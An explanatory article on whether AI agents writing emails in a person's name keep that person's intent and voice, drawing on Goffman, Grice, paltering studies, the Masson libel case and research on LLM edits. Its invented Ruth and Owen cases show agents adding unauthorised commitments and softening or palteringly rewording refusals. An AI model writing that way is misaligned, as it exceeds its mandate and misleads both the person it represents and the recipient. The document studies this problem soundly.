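# Faithful representation of a person by an AI agent

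## Who is speaking when an AI agent writes for someone?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person with some independence. Many of those tasks involve writing in the person's name: correcting an email, drafting one from a few notes, or replying to other people unsupervised. Such text represents the person faithfully when it keeps their meaning and voice. Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines the wider field as communication between people in which a computational agent works for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages".

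For example, a freelance illustrator named Ruth has billed a publisher $1,200 for a book cover. The art director thinks the price is high and asks for 20 per cent off. Ruth doesn't want to write the reply herself, so she types to her agent, "Say no to the discount, but nicely. I want to keep working with them." The agent writes an email in the first person, signs it with Ruth's name and sends it from her address.

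Ruth is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent writes. The art director is the recipient and, because the two are bargaining, also Ruth's counterparty. Ruth's intent is what she means to convey, how firmly, and what she means to bring about. Here, she wants the haggling to stop and the commissions to continue. Her voice is the writing habits by which the art director would recognise an email as hers, perhaps short sentences and a joke near the end. Her mandate to the agent is what she has authorised it to say, disclose or agree to. It covers a refusal but not an offer to let the publisher pay in instalments, so an agent that adds such an offer to soften the refusal exceeds its mandate. Fidelity is how closely the email keeps to Ruth's intent and voice. Distortion is any change in meaning, strength, emphasis, commitment or apparent personality that she did not ask for.

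### One speaker, three roles

In everyday talk, one person fills all the roles that the word "speaker" covers. In the essay "Footing", published in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) separated three of them: the animator, who physically produces the utterance; the author, who has selected the sentiments and the words; and the principal, "someone who is committed to what the words say". He called the way these roles are distributed in a given utterance its "production format". Goffman borrowed "principal" from the law, and the term applies to Ruth unchanged.

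Different people often fill these roles. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud animates words that someone else composed and swore to. Goffman gives the more complex case of a simultaneous interpreter at a political speech, where listeners hear the interpreter, the politician is committed to the content, and a speechwriter wrote the original.

AI agents produce several such formats. Suppose Ruth writes the reply herself and asks the agent only to correct it. She remains author and principal, and she presses send. But she can still lose some of the authorship. Google's help page says that Gmail's "Help me write" tool has buttons marked Formalize, Friendly and Shorten. A person who presses Formalize lets the tool choose the wording of sentences they wrote themselves.

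When the agent drafts from Ruth's notes, the two of them share the role Goffman calls the author. Ruth chooses the sentiment, a warm refusal, and the agent chooses the words. Where her note leaves gaps, the agent decides the sentiment too, including whether to give a reason, apologise or mention the next book. Ruth can still read the result before she sends it. When the agent sends its own emails or answers the art director's follow-up questions, it is both author and animator. Ruth is then only the principal, the role that bears the consequences.

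Hancock and colleagues sort these systems partly by magnitude and autonomy. Magnitude is how much of the message the software changes, from a spelling error to the whole text, and it is the main difference between correcting and drafting. Autonomy is how far the software works without the sender's supervision, and it distinguishes speaking alone from both. The two can vary separately. An agent that sends "Thanks, received" unprompted has high autonomy but has written only two words, while a four-page letter that Ruth reads closely before signing may be nearly all machine-written and still fully supervised.

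### How one party's words commit another

Goffman's scheme identifies whom the words commit, but it doesn't explain how words that Ruth neither wrote nor saw can commit her. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* offers an answer for human spokespersons, starting with acts other than speech. If a homeowner gives someone a power of attorney and that person signs the closing papers, the homeowner has sold the house. Similarly, a spokesperson's statement commits the principal as if he had made it in person, even if he is asleep at the time, provided that he has authorised the spokesperson and that the audience understands what spokespersons are for and knows that this person is one. The principal also bears the blame. If Richard Nixon's spokesman passed on something that Nixon knew to be false, then Nixon lied, not the spokesman.

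A fixed message is the simple case. A spokesperson who answers questions in her own words raises a harder problem, because the principal cannot have intended sentences he never foresaw. Ludwig attributes the gist to the principal and the details to the spokesperson. When Marie Harf of the US State Department told an interviewer "I think there's a few stages here" about the plan against the Islamic State, the administration thereby claimed to have a plan in stages, but claimed nothing about what Harf thought. The principal may disavow anything that exceeds the spokesperson's authority or is more detailed than what he had in mind when he instructed her. This right weakens with time, because people will often take him to have endorsed what she said if he knew about it and could have objected but did not.

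Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can speak as someone's proxy. Green and Michel (2022) argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could perform speech acts as a proxy, even without conscious intentions, so long as it stays within commitments its principal already has. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) deny in *AI assertion* that language models assert anything on their own account, since an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with, but they accept that people can use such models to generate proxy assertions. On either view, the claims in an email written by an agent can commit the person it writes for.

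But Green and Michel's condition is more restrictive than it looks. One of their examples is a state that taxes income at 6 per cent. The state is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, and a tax collector's letter only calculates the amount. Ruth's refusal is a little like that, but the offer of instalments is not, because nothing Ruth had already committed to entails it.

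Ludwig's second condition causes more trouble. His spokespersons speak openly as themselves. If Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis had said "I did not order any surveillance," listeners would have taken "I" to mean Lewis. When Ruth's agent writes "I", the word refers to Ruth, and the art director does not know that an agent is involved. Hancock and colleagues noted that senders commonly do not disclose the AI's part, so recipients presumably take the message as the sender's own. An undisclosed agent is therefore closer to a ghostwriter than to a spokesperson. If Ruth reads the draft and sends it, she asserts what it contains. If she does not read it, the agent is neither her ghostwriter nor her spokesperson, because she has not made the statement and the art director never agreed to let anyone make it for her.

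For Ruth this is worse than having a spokesperson. Someone listening to Harf can separate the policy from the phrasing, but the art director will read every phrase as Ruth's choice. If the agent wrote that she can't offer a discount "at this time", he may reasonably ask again in March.

The law of agency, in which the agent is a person, has a doctrine for a similar gap between what a principal authorised and what an outsider could see. *Actual* authority is what the principal has really conferred, expressly or by implication. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), *ostensible* authority arises when the principal's words or conduct represent to a third party that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on that. The principal can then be bound without any express grant. Giving an AI agent free use of one's mailbox looks like conduct of this kind, although that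 is an argument by analogy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives a practical reason for the doctrine: if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the imprudent ones, the rules would favour them in every respect, and they would never get the benefit of having others act for them. Ruth may therefore have to answer for more than she authorised her agent to do.

### What the agent has to go on

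How accurately an agent represents Ruth depends first on the information it has. A language model ordinarily retains nothing about her between sessions, so other software has to add any information about her to the text the model reads before it starts to write.

The person first gives the agent an instruction, usually a short one. Google advises users of "Help me write" to name the recipient, state the subject and the action required, describe the tone, and point to a specific email or file when facts matter. Ruth's note includes some of this, but the agent has to interpret "nicely."

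Standing files come next. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on one's own computer, documents them in unusual detail. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the software starts every session by loading a file of operating instructions and another that sets the agent's persona and tone. An optional third file describes the user's preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects in up to 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words. Memory is kept in separate files. A daily log records recent events, and the documentation recommends reading today's and yesterday's. A curated long-term file holds lasting facts and decisions, and the agent should load it only in private sessions with its owner. This protects privacy, but an agent speaking for its owner in a group chat then works without the main record of what the owner has decided.

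Little of this describes how the owner writes to other people. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the persona file holds the agent's own voice. One version of the default template tells the agent to speak as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to post on their behalf, and another includes the line "You're not the user's voice". Even in the user file, the sample entry from OpenClaw's *USER.md* template is a preference for concise progress updates, which concerns how the owner likes to be written to.

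Past messages fill some of that gap. Since May 2026, Gmail's tool has drafted emails to match the tone and style of the user's earlier ones, using relevant facts from Gmail and Drive (Google, *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail*, 2026). A Google representative quoted by Fortune (2026) said the tool analyses writing style, typical greetings and sign-offs, and "what's going on in your life". A Sources button shows which emails and documents went into a draft, which helps Ruth check where a fact came from but is less useful for checking tone.

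The last source is everyday use. An agent that keeps a running conversation with its owner picks up the topics she raises, the way she phrases requests and her complaints about earlier drafts, and it may also read documents on her computer. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 OpenClaw agents on the social network Moltbook with their owners' posts on Twitter/X and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users. This was true even of agents whose owners had written no public bio for them, which suggests that owners shape their agents without trying to. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers couldn't see the agents' private configuration files, which owners who skipped the bio may still have filled in.

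Even after all this, the agent has to guess at things Ruth never had reason to write down. Her old emails may contain a dozen refusals to strangers but none to this art director, whom she has known for years. Nothing on file records whether she would accept 5 per cent off if pressed, or whether she would rather lose the client than seem to waver. A human assistant might ask her, and an agent can too, but a tool that turns a one-line prompt into a finished email usually fills the gaps itself, and the sentences based on guesses look just like those based on her instruction.

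### Putting a number on "close"

Many researchers who measure how far a draft has drifted from its principal use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text. In a meaning embedding, texts with similar content get similar lists, as "I can't make Friday" and "Friday won't work for me" would. A style embedding should reflect how a text is written, regardless of its content. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train one. They take texts whose authors they know and adjust the model so that texts by the same author get similar lists and texts in different styles get different ones, even when the subject varies.

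The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

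In a hypothetical style embedding with only two numbers, Ruth's own emails are at (3, 4), the agent's draft is at (12, 5), and a typical email the same model writes with no information about Ruth is at (1, 0). These vectors have lengths 5, 13 and 1.

- Ruth and the draft: (3 × 12 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86
- The draft and the typical model email: 12/13 ≈ 0.92
- Ruth and the typical model email: 3/5 = 0.60

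The draft is much more like Ruth's writing than the model's default is, but it is still closer to the default than to Ruth's writing. Comparing the same texts with a meaning embedding could produce a quite different result. If Ruth's own version of the refusal were at (4, 3) and the draft at (3, 4), their cosine similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, so the two would have nearly the same content despite the noticeable difference in style. Adding "at this time" to the draft might barely change that figure, but it would give the art director a reason to ask again.

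A similarity of 0.86 means little unless it is compared with other figures from the same embedding, such as the similarity of Ruth's emails to one another or to a stranger's. The choice of embedding also matters. Baumler and colleagues chose a model called LUAR because it was best at matching texts to authors within their own data, though they acknowledge that other models may do better on standard benchmarks. They also point out that style has many independent features, so a text can become more like its author's writing without becoming any less like the model's. An embedding with several hundred numbers has plenty of room to show this, while one with only two is too small to show it properly.

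## When is an accurate message still unfaithful?

Someone checking Ruth's email for false sentences would have passed "at this time", the phrase that invites the art director to ask again.

A second invented case has more parts that can go wrong. Owen runs the software team at a company that sells booking systems to hotels. Helen, the product director, wants to release a new version in June and has asked Owen whether he supports that date. His testers asked him for three more weeks in March, and asked again last Tuesday. He told nobody. Now he types a note to his agent and asks it to write to Helen:

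> can't support the June date. testers asked twice for 3 more weeks. should have said so sooner

A faithful email could simply say, "Helen, I can't support the June date. The testers have asked me twice for three more weeks, and I should have told you sooner." Owen refuses, gives his reason and admits a fault. An agent can make this email unfaithful in at least seven ways without writing anything untrue.

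### One note, seven distortions

Suppose the agent softens the opening.

> I have some concerns about the June date. The testers have asked me twice for three more weeks, and I should have told you sooner.

The message is true, because Owen does have concerns. But he had made a decision, and the message mentions only concerns, which Helen can weigh against the marketing plan and still release in June. The agent has misrepresented his stance, meaning the position he takes and how sure he is of it. The agent could also overstate his stance. "Nobody in testing thinks June is realistic" may well be true, but it is a bigger claim than Owen chose to make.

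A polite agent might go further and change what Owen is doing.

> Would you be open to moving the June date? The testers have asked me twice for three more weeks. It's a pity this didn't come up sooner.

The first sentence is a question, so it can't be false, but it turns Owen's refusal into a request that Helen can decline. The message also replaces his apology with a remark that something was a pity, so he no longer accepts blame.

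Omission can be as small as one word.

> I can't support the June date, because the testers have asked me for three more weeks. I should have told you sooner.

Without "twice", Helen doesn't learn that Owen had already ignored the testers once. He apologized for weeks of silence, but she will think he is apologizing for a slow reply.

A misleading implication does more than withhold a fact, because it supplies a false one.

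> The testers asked me on Tuesday for three more weeks, so I can't support the June date. I should have told you sooner.

They did ask on Tuesday. But Helen will assume that Owen first heard of the problem then, and she may even think he is being a little hard on himself.

The agent can keep every item in the note and still shift the emphasis.

> Thanks for pulling the June plan together. I can't support the date because the testers have asked me twice for three more weeks. I should have told you that sooner.

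The agent moved Owen's refusal from first to last, putting it in a subordinate clause after a thank-you. A director with two hundred unread emails may stop reading before she reaches it.

An agent can also be unfaithful by adding a commitment that looks helpful. Suppose it writes the plain version and then adds, "I'll send you a new date by Friday." Owen never agreed to Friday and may not have a date by then, but Helen will plan around it. A check for accuracy won't catch this either, because a promise is neither true nor false when someone makes it.

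Finally, the agent can lose his voice.

> I am not in a position to support the proposed June date. The testing team has requested an additional three weeks on two occasions, and I acknowledge that I should have informed you sooner.

The message keeps the refusal, the reason and the admission. But in six years of working with Helen, Owen has never used a word as formal as "informed" with her. She may wonder whether he is trying to create a written record, or whether a lawyer has been helping him.

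A real draft would probably mix several of these, as in "Thanks for pulling the June plan together! The testers asked on Tuesday for a bit more time, so I have some concerns about the date. Could we find a moment to talk?" This message is friendly, tidy and accurate, but it leaves out the refusal, the number of weeks, the earlier request and the admission.

### How Helen gets from the words to a conclusion

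*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how people convey more than they state. Grice separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys without saying. Listeners infer what is implicated by assuming that the speaker is following the cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point.

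Grice divided the cooperative principle into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

Grice's best-known example is a reference for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Because the teacher knows the student and knows that the employer wants more than this, the employer concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it.

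Helen can reason about "I have some concerns about the June date" in the same way:

1. She asked Owen whether he supports June, and he has answered that he has some concerns.
2. He knows whether he supports the date, and he knows that this is what she asked.
3. If he opposed it, "some concerns" would be less than she needs, and a cooperative colleague would have told her outright.
4. So he doesn't oppose it, and June can go ahead if she deals with the concerns.

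Each step is sensible, but the conclusion is wrong. Grice pointed out that what someone says can be true while what they implicate is false, because the implicature depends on the act of saying it, or on "putting it that way". So checking each sentence against the facts can't protect Owen.

Hedges often make an accurate message misleading by suggesting doubt that the person doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* discusses someone who says that a thing looks red to them. The speaker seems to suggest some doubt about whether it is red, even though the remark can be true when there is none. Similarly, an agent that conveys a firm refusal as "It looks to me as though June is too early" makes the person sound unsure.

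Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, without contradicting what they said, and an editor can use this as a practical check. Owen could write, "I have some concerns about the June date, and in fact I can't support it." The second half doesn't contradict the first, but it would surprise Helen, which would show that the first half alone had implied he could support the date.

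On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if, among other conditions, he thinks the listener can work it out. Owen had no such thought, because an agent chose the words. Strictly speaking, then, he hasn't implicated that June can go ahead, and perhaps nobody has. Helen reaches that conclusion anyway, because she assumes Owen chose "some concerns" over stronger words. The teacher in Grice's example leaves things out openly and expects the employer to notice. Owen's case is closer to what Grice called quietly violating a maxim, which makes a speaker "liable to mislead", except that Owen doesn't know he is doing it.

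On Grice's account, readers can infer different things from the same words, because implicature depends on background knowledge that both sides share. He also allowed for other maxims, such as "Be polite". In an office where everyone writes "some concerns" to mean no, Helen would read the phrase as a refusal. An agent that doesn't know the office can't tell whether she will read it that way or take it literally.

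### When people mislead with the truth on purpose

Experiments on deliberate deception give some idea of how much a true but misleading sentence can change what people believe. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Paltering differs from lying because the statements are true, and from deception by omission because the deceiver says something misleading rather than staying silent while the other person remains mistaken.

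In one experiment, 80 students each played a land seller and negotiated face to face with a trained actor playing the buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some claimed they would build housing, and some paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

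Immediately afterwards, 92 per cent of the sellers who had heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8 per cent of those who had heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who had heard the lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The differences between palter and lie were not statistically significant. After the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans, sellers rated the honest buyers 5.99 out of 7 for honesty, the palterers 2.98 and the liars 2.32.

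So the sellers got almost no protection from the individual sentence being true, and it did little for the buyer's reputation once they found out. In Owen's case, nobody set out to deceive Helen, but her belief about June is the same as if someone had. She should blame him less, but only if she learns that he didn't choose the words, and the email has his name on it.

Helen had asked Owen directly, and people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question. Rogers and colleagues asked participants to imagine misleading a buyer about a used car. Participants rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if the buyer had only voiced an assumption about it.

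In an online version of the land negotiation, the researchers told some buyers to answer the question about their plans accurately, directly and without lying. A fifth of them paltered anyway. If people told to be honest still do this, telling an agent not to write anything false is unlikely to be enough.

Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors. Questions about data in some of her other papers led her co-authors to report who had collected the data for each study. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49* records their answers. Three of the four said she was involved in collecting data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth didn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

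### How much may someone change another person's words?

Journalists face this question whenever they tidy up a quotation, and American courts have had to answer it in libel cases. In 1983 *The New Yorker* published an article by Janet Malcolm about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Masson sued over several passages that quoted him. In six of them, the quoted words didn't match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said that some of their conversations weren't recorded.

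In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Masson argued that any deliberate change to a quotation beyond grammar and syntax should count as a knowing falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule because reporters have to make rambling speech readable, and the majority could think of no way to separate that kind of editing from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader". The Court held that an altered quotation counts as knowingly false only if the alteration makes "a material change in the meaning".

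An invented quotation can injure someone by attributing a false fact to them, or by being worded in a way that suggests an attitude they don't hold. Malcolm quoted Masson as predicting that other analysts would call him, after Freud, the greatest analyst who ever lived. The boast could hurt him whether or not the description was true.

Some of the passages closely resemble what can happen to Owen's note:

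- Masson said on tape that he took the name Moussaieff because he "just liked it". Malcolm wrote "it sounded better". The majority found this change immaterial.
- He had ended a lecture by calling psychoanalysis sterile. Asked why, he said on tape that it was true and that he really believed it. In the article he says that he doesn't know why he put it in. A conviction has become a whim, much as Owen's refusal became a concern.
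- Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was the honourable thing to do, because he would save face, and because he might one day get his job back. Masson's comment was that Eissler "had the wrong man". Malcolm cut the last two reasons, so Masson appeared to be refusing to act honourably when he had also been turning down a bargain.

The majority held that a jury could find a material change in five of the six passages, including the last two. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury eventually found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

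The lower court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because readers take quotation marks to indicate the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. An agent that writes as Owen, with no visible reporter in between, has even less excuse for replacing "can't support" with "some concerns" because it seems a reasonable interpretation.

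Justice White thought the majority too lenient. In his view, a reporter who puts quotation marks around words she knows the speaker didn't use has already told a falsehood, and under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". An author who isn't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks, and an agent could similarly write openly as Owen's assistant. But White's objection applies less to an agent, because Owen asked for someone else's wording and Masson didn't. Material change of meaning seems the better standard for Owen, but unlike libel law, it should also cover changes that don't damage his reputation. "I have some concerns" would misrepresent Owen even though it might well make him look more agreeable than he is.

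Court interpreters work under stricter rules. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) requires them to give the "closest natural equivalent" of what a speaker said, without altering, omitting or adding to the meaning. They must preserve the speaker's style or register (how formal or educated the language is), ambiguities and misstatements, even when the speaker is rambling or obscene. They must also correct any mistakes of their own that they discover during the proceeding. The federal standard, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* reproduces, also requires an interpretation that "preserves the level of language used".

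A jury may judge a witness partly by how she talks, so a court interpreter who turned her slang into educated prose would be changing the evidence. By the same standard, "I am not in a position to support the proposed June date" is an unfaithful version of Owen's refusal, even though it is just as firm.

Yet most people who ask an agent for help want it to remove some of the clutter from what they say, and other professions allow such editing. According to the U.S. Courts, conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, adopt the speaker's tone and convictions and often adjust the speech. Reporters for Hansard, the official record of debates in the British Parliament, edit too. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) quotes Hansard's working definition, under which reporters omit repetitions and correct obvious mistakes but leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates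 the argument".

People can still disagree about what that allows. In Hansard's *Official Report*, the Speaker reads out the definition after a member complains that the printed text didn't accurately reflect what the Prime Minister had said. Australia's parliament varies the rule depending on what is at stake. According to its *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors make minimal changes to ordinary speeches, stay closer to the exact words on politically sensitive subjects, and generally leave committee witnesses' words alone, even when they are confusing.

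This is a sensible model for an agent. It can edit Owen's greeting and the order of his minor details a good deal, but it should change his refusal and his admission very little, because Helen will act on the refusal and may remember the admission for years. Departures also don't have to count equally. Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025), in *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, assessed interpreters at a United Nations conference by grading each mismatch with the original speech as minor, major or critical.

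### Why not just send the note?

Editing is risky, but the agent could also mislead Helen by sending her exactly what Owen typed: "testers asked twice for 3 more weeks. should have said so sooner". Owen left out the subject of the second sentence because it was obvious to him that he meant himself. Helen could easily read his apology as a complaint about the testers.

The majority in *Masson* made the same point about journalism, that an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context. Under Iowa's code, word-for-word interpretation is inappropriate when it distorts what the speaker said. The court interpreter Estrada explains in *On Verbatim* that "word for word" is the rule for court reporters, whose job is to preserve the record, while interpreters swear to interpret "accurately and faithfully". Korp Edwards (2012) writes in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III* that an interpretation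 is accurate if it matches every unit of meaning in the original, and that there are many ways to do this.

Sometimes no version of a message can preserve everything in the original. *Warts and All*, an article from NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters and translators, describes the problem of translating a defendant's barely decipherable writing. A translation as awkward as the original would be so cumbersome that no judge would read it, but a smooth one could hide how little education the defendant had. Owen's case is easier because he jotted his note down for a piece of software, in a clipped style he doesn't use with Helen. An agent that copied the note would keep the wrong voice as well as the ambiguity.

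### Would Owen endorse it, and would Helen conclude the same?

Neither true sentences nor exact wording guarantees a faithful email, so faithfulness needs another test. One possible test is whether Owen would stand by the email's wording after someone showed him how it differs from what he meant. Someone has to show him the differences because a person who only reads a fluent draft may not notice that "can't support" has become "some concerns".

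Under the other candidate test, an email is faithful if Helen, the recipient, would draw the same conclusions from it as from a full and careful explanation by Owen himself. Libel law has long used a similar test. The majority in *Masson* cited the rule that a statement is false only if it would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth. Korp Edwards similarly describes the purpose of court interpreting as giving the listener an experience as close as possible to the one they would have had without a language barrier.

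The two tests usually agree. For example, "Would you be open to moving the June date?" fails both because Owen wouldn't endorse it and Helen would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In a variant of the case, one fact is different. Helen joined the company last month from a firm where people refused things outright. Owen's previous director understood "some concerns" as a refusal, and Owen has written that way for years. When someone shows him the difference between his note and the draft, he approves the draft because that's how people put things here. Helen reads it, concludes that June can go ahead, and books the launch event.

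The recipient test gives the better answer here. Owen wanted the date to move, and the result he wanted is part of his intent. He approved the wording because he wrongly predicted how Helen would read it, and his approval doesn't change how she reads it.

With voice, the reverse is true. Suppose the stiff email about "two occasions" goes to a hotel chain's project manager who has never heard from Owen before. She draws all the right conclusions about June, the testers and whose fault it was, and doesn't know he normally writes differently. Owen hates the email, and only he can object to it. The recipient test doesn't identify the problem, because she would draw the same conclusions from a version in his own voice.

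The email about Tuesday is a harder case than either. If the agent showed Owen the difference, he might well say that every word is true and tell it to send the email. People judge their own palters leniently. In another used-car experiment by Rogers and colleagues, a buyer asked about engine problems, and the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather, leaving out that it had twice failed to start. Participants in the seller's role rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, while those in the buyer's role rated the seller's at 2.49. In the online land negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers rated it at 2.8.

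Owen may have approved the email because he decided he would rather Helen didn't know about March. If so, the email is faithful to him but deceives her, and whether the agent should send it depends on what the agent owes Helen. Or he may still want to own up, and have let the sentence through because it was true. Then the email misrepresents him even though he approved it. The agent can't tell which is the case by asking him whether he endorses the wording.

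The agent can ask Owen what he wants Helen to conclude from the email. He is much less likely to say yes without thinking to "Do you want Helen to think you first heard about this on Tuesday?" than to "Is this OK to send?" The agent, or whoever is checking its work, can then show the draft to someone who knows roughly what Helen knows and ask what they would conclude from it. If their answer matches Owen's, the email has kept his meaning, and he can decide for himself whether it sounds like him.

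How well this combined test works depends on the questions. Grice noted that the list of things a remark might implicate can be open-ended, so nobody can ask Owen to approve every possible conclusion. But Helen will act on only a few of them: whether June can go ahead, how long Owen has known, and what he has promised to do next.

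## Do AI edits change what a writer meant?

Owen's bad emails are invented, so they can't show how often real systems write like that. To find out, researchers need both a text that an AI wrote or edited and some record of what the writer meant. Such records are much rarer than the texts, which are easy to collect, and some striking findings come from studies that had none.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models consistently change the intended meaning of human writing. They examined essays that people wrote with access to a chatbot, older essays that the researchers had models edit, and peer reviews from an AI conference. The strongest evidence for their conclusion comes from the older essays, which were the only texts that came with their writers' own revisions.

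### A rise in neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them a chatbot, and the other 45 wrote without one. Many of the 55 ignored the chatbot or asked it only for information and advice. Before analysing the results, the researchers separated these people from the heavy users, who had let the model write much of their essays. They judged how much each person had relied on the model from the chat transcripts, the finished essays and the participants' own estimates. The test statistics imply about 26 heavy users.

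A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9 per cent more common among heavy users than in the control group, who wrote without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the control essays were neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the control group and reported struggling just as much. The light users' ratings were close to those of the control group.

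The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with a firm view on money may have needed less help, while people without one, who would have written neutral essays anyway, may have had the chatbot write the whole essay. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of offering a chatbot rather than of relying on one.

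A bigger gap is that the questionnaire before the essay covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but didn't ask what participants thought about money. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the neutral essays fail to convey users' actual opinions, but they had no record of those opinions to compare the essays with. In one published transcript, a heavy user told the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them happy, so the neutral essay followed their instructions. In another, the user requested an objective opening and a more subjective second paragraph, and later typed "Now reach a conclusion." That user let the model choose the conclusion, and nobody knows whether they agreed with it.

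The peer reviews have the same gap. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations did not allow reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but detection software classed 21 per cent of some 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI-generated review, and used a model to pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The AI-generated reviews were 32 per cent less likely to name clarity as a strength and 58 per cent less likely to name a lack of it as a weakness. They praised reproducibility more than twice as often. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the paper's abstract overstates the difference as a full point.

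Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. A reviewer who has a chatbot write the review may have barely read the paper and may have no opinion of its clarity for the chatbot to distort. The review then contains judgements the reviewer never made, which is arguably worse for science than a shift of emphasis, but is a different problem from an edit that changes what the writer meant.

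### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

Self-selection can't explain the editing results, because Abdulhai and colleagues chose both the essays and the instructions. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The writers had each written a first draft, received feedback from an expert and revised the draft themselves. The researchers gave the first drafts to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, or expand it. In some runs the model also received the expert's feedback.

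When writers revised their own essays, the frequency of pronouns, adjectives and emotional words typically changed by less than 5 per cent. Models told simply to revise the essays made them less personal and more emotional. They cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative words.

The researchers compared vocabulary using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their vocabularies differ more. The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

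The instruction that the researchers called minimal was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." With this instruction, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, and their average vocabulary scores were between 0.57 and 0.62. But a human editor given the same instruction could reasonably replace every sentence.

The grammar instruction is a fairer test of light editing, and its results depended heavily on whether the model was given the expert's feedback. The researchers measured changes in meaning as distances between embeddings, after reducing each embedding to two numbers that capture the main differences among the essays. With one embedding model, grammar edits without feedback moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With feedback, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved them about three times as far, by 0.033 and 0.042. A model given both advice on improving an argument and an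 instruction to correct grammar may well act on both. With another embedding model, grammar edits alone moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the "minimal" rewrites. So asking only for grammar edits seems to preserve most of the meaning.

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports that language models routinely over-correct learners' English, mixing necessary fixes with changes for fluency. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) presents a method that reduces over-correction by asking a model for several corrected versions and accepting only the edits that enough of them share. This works because the model tends to correct a real error the same way each time, while its stylistic changes vary. The method doesn't fix errors that the model misses.

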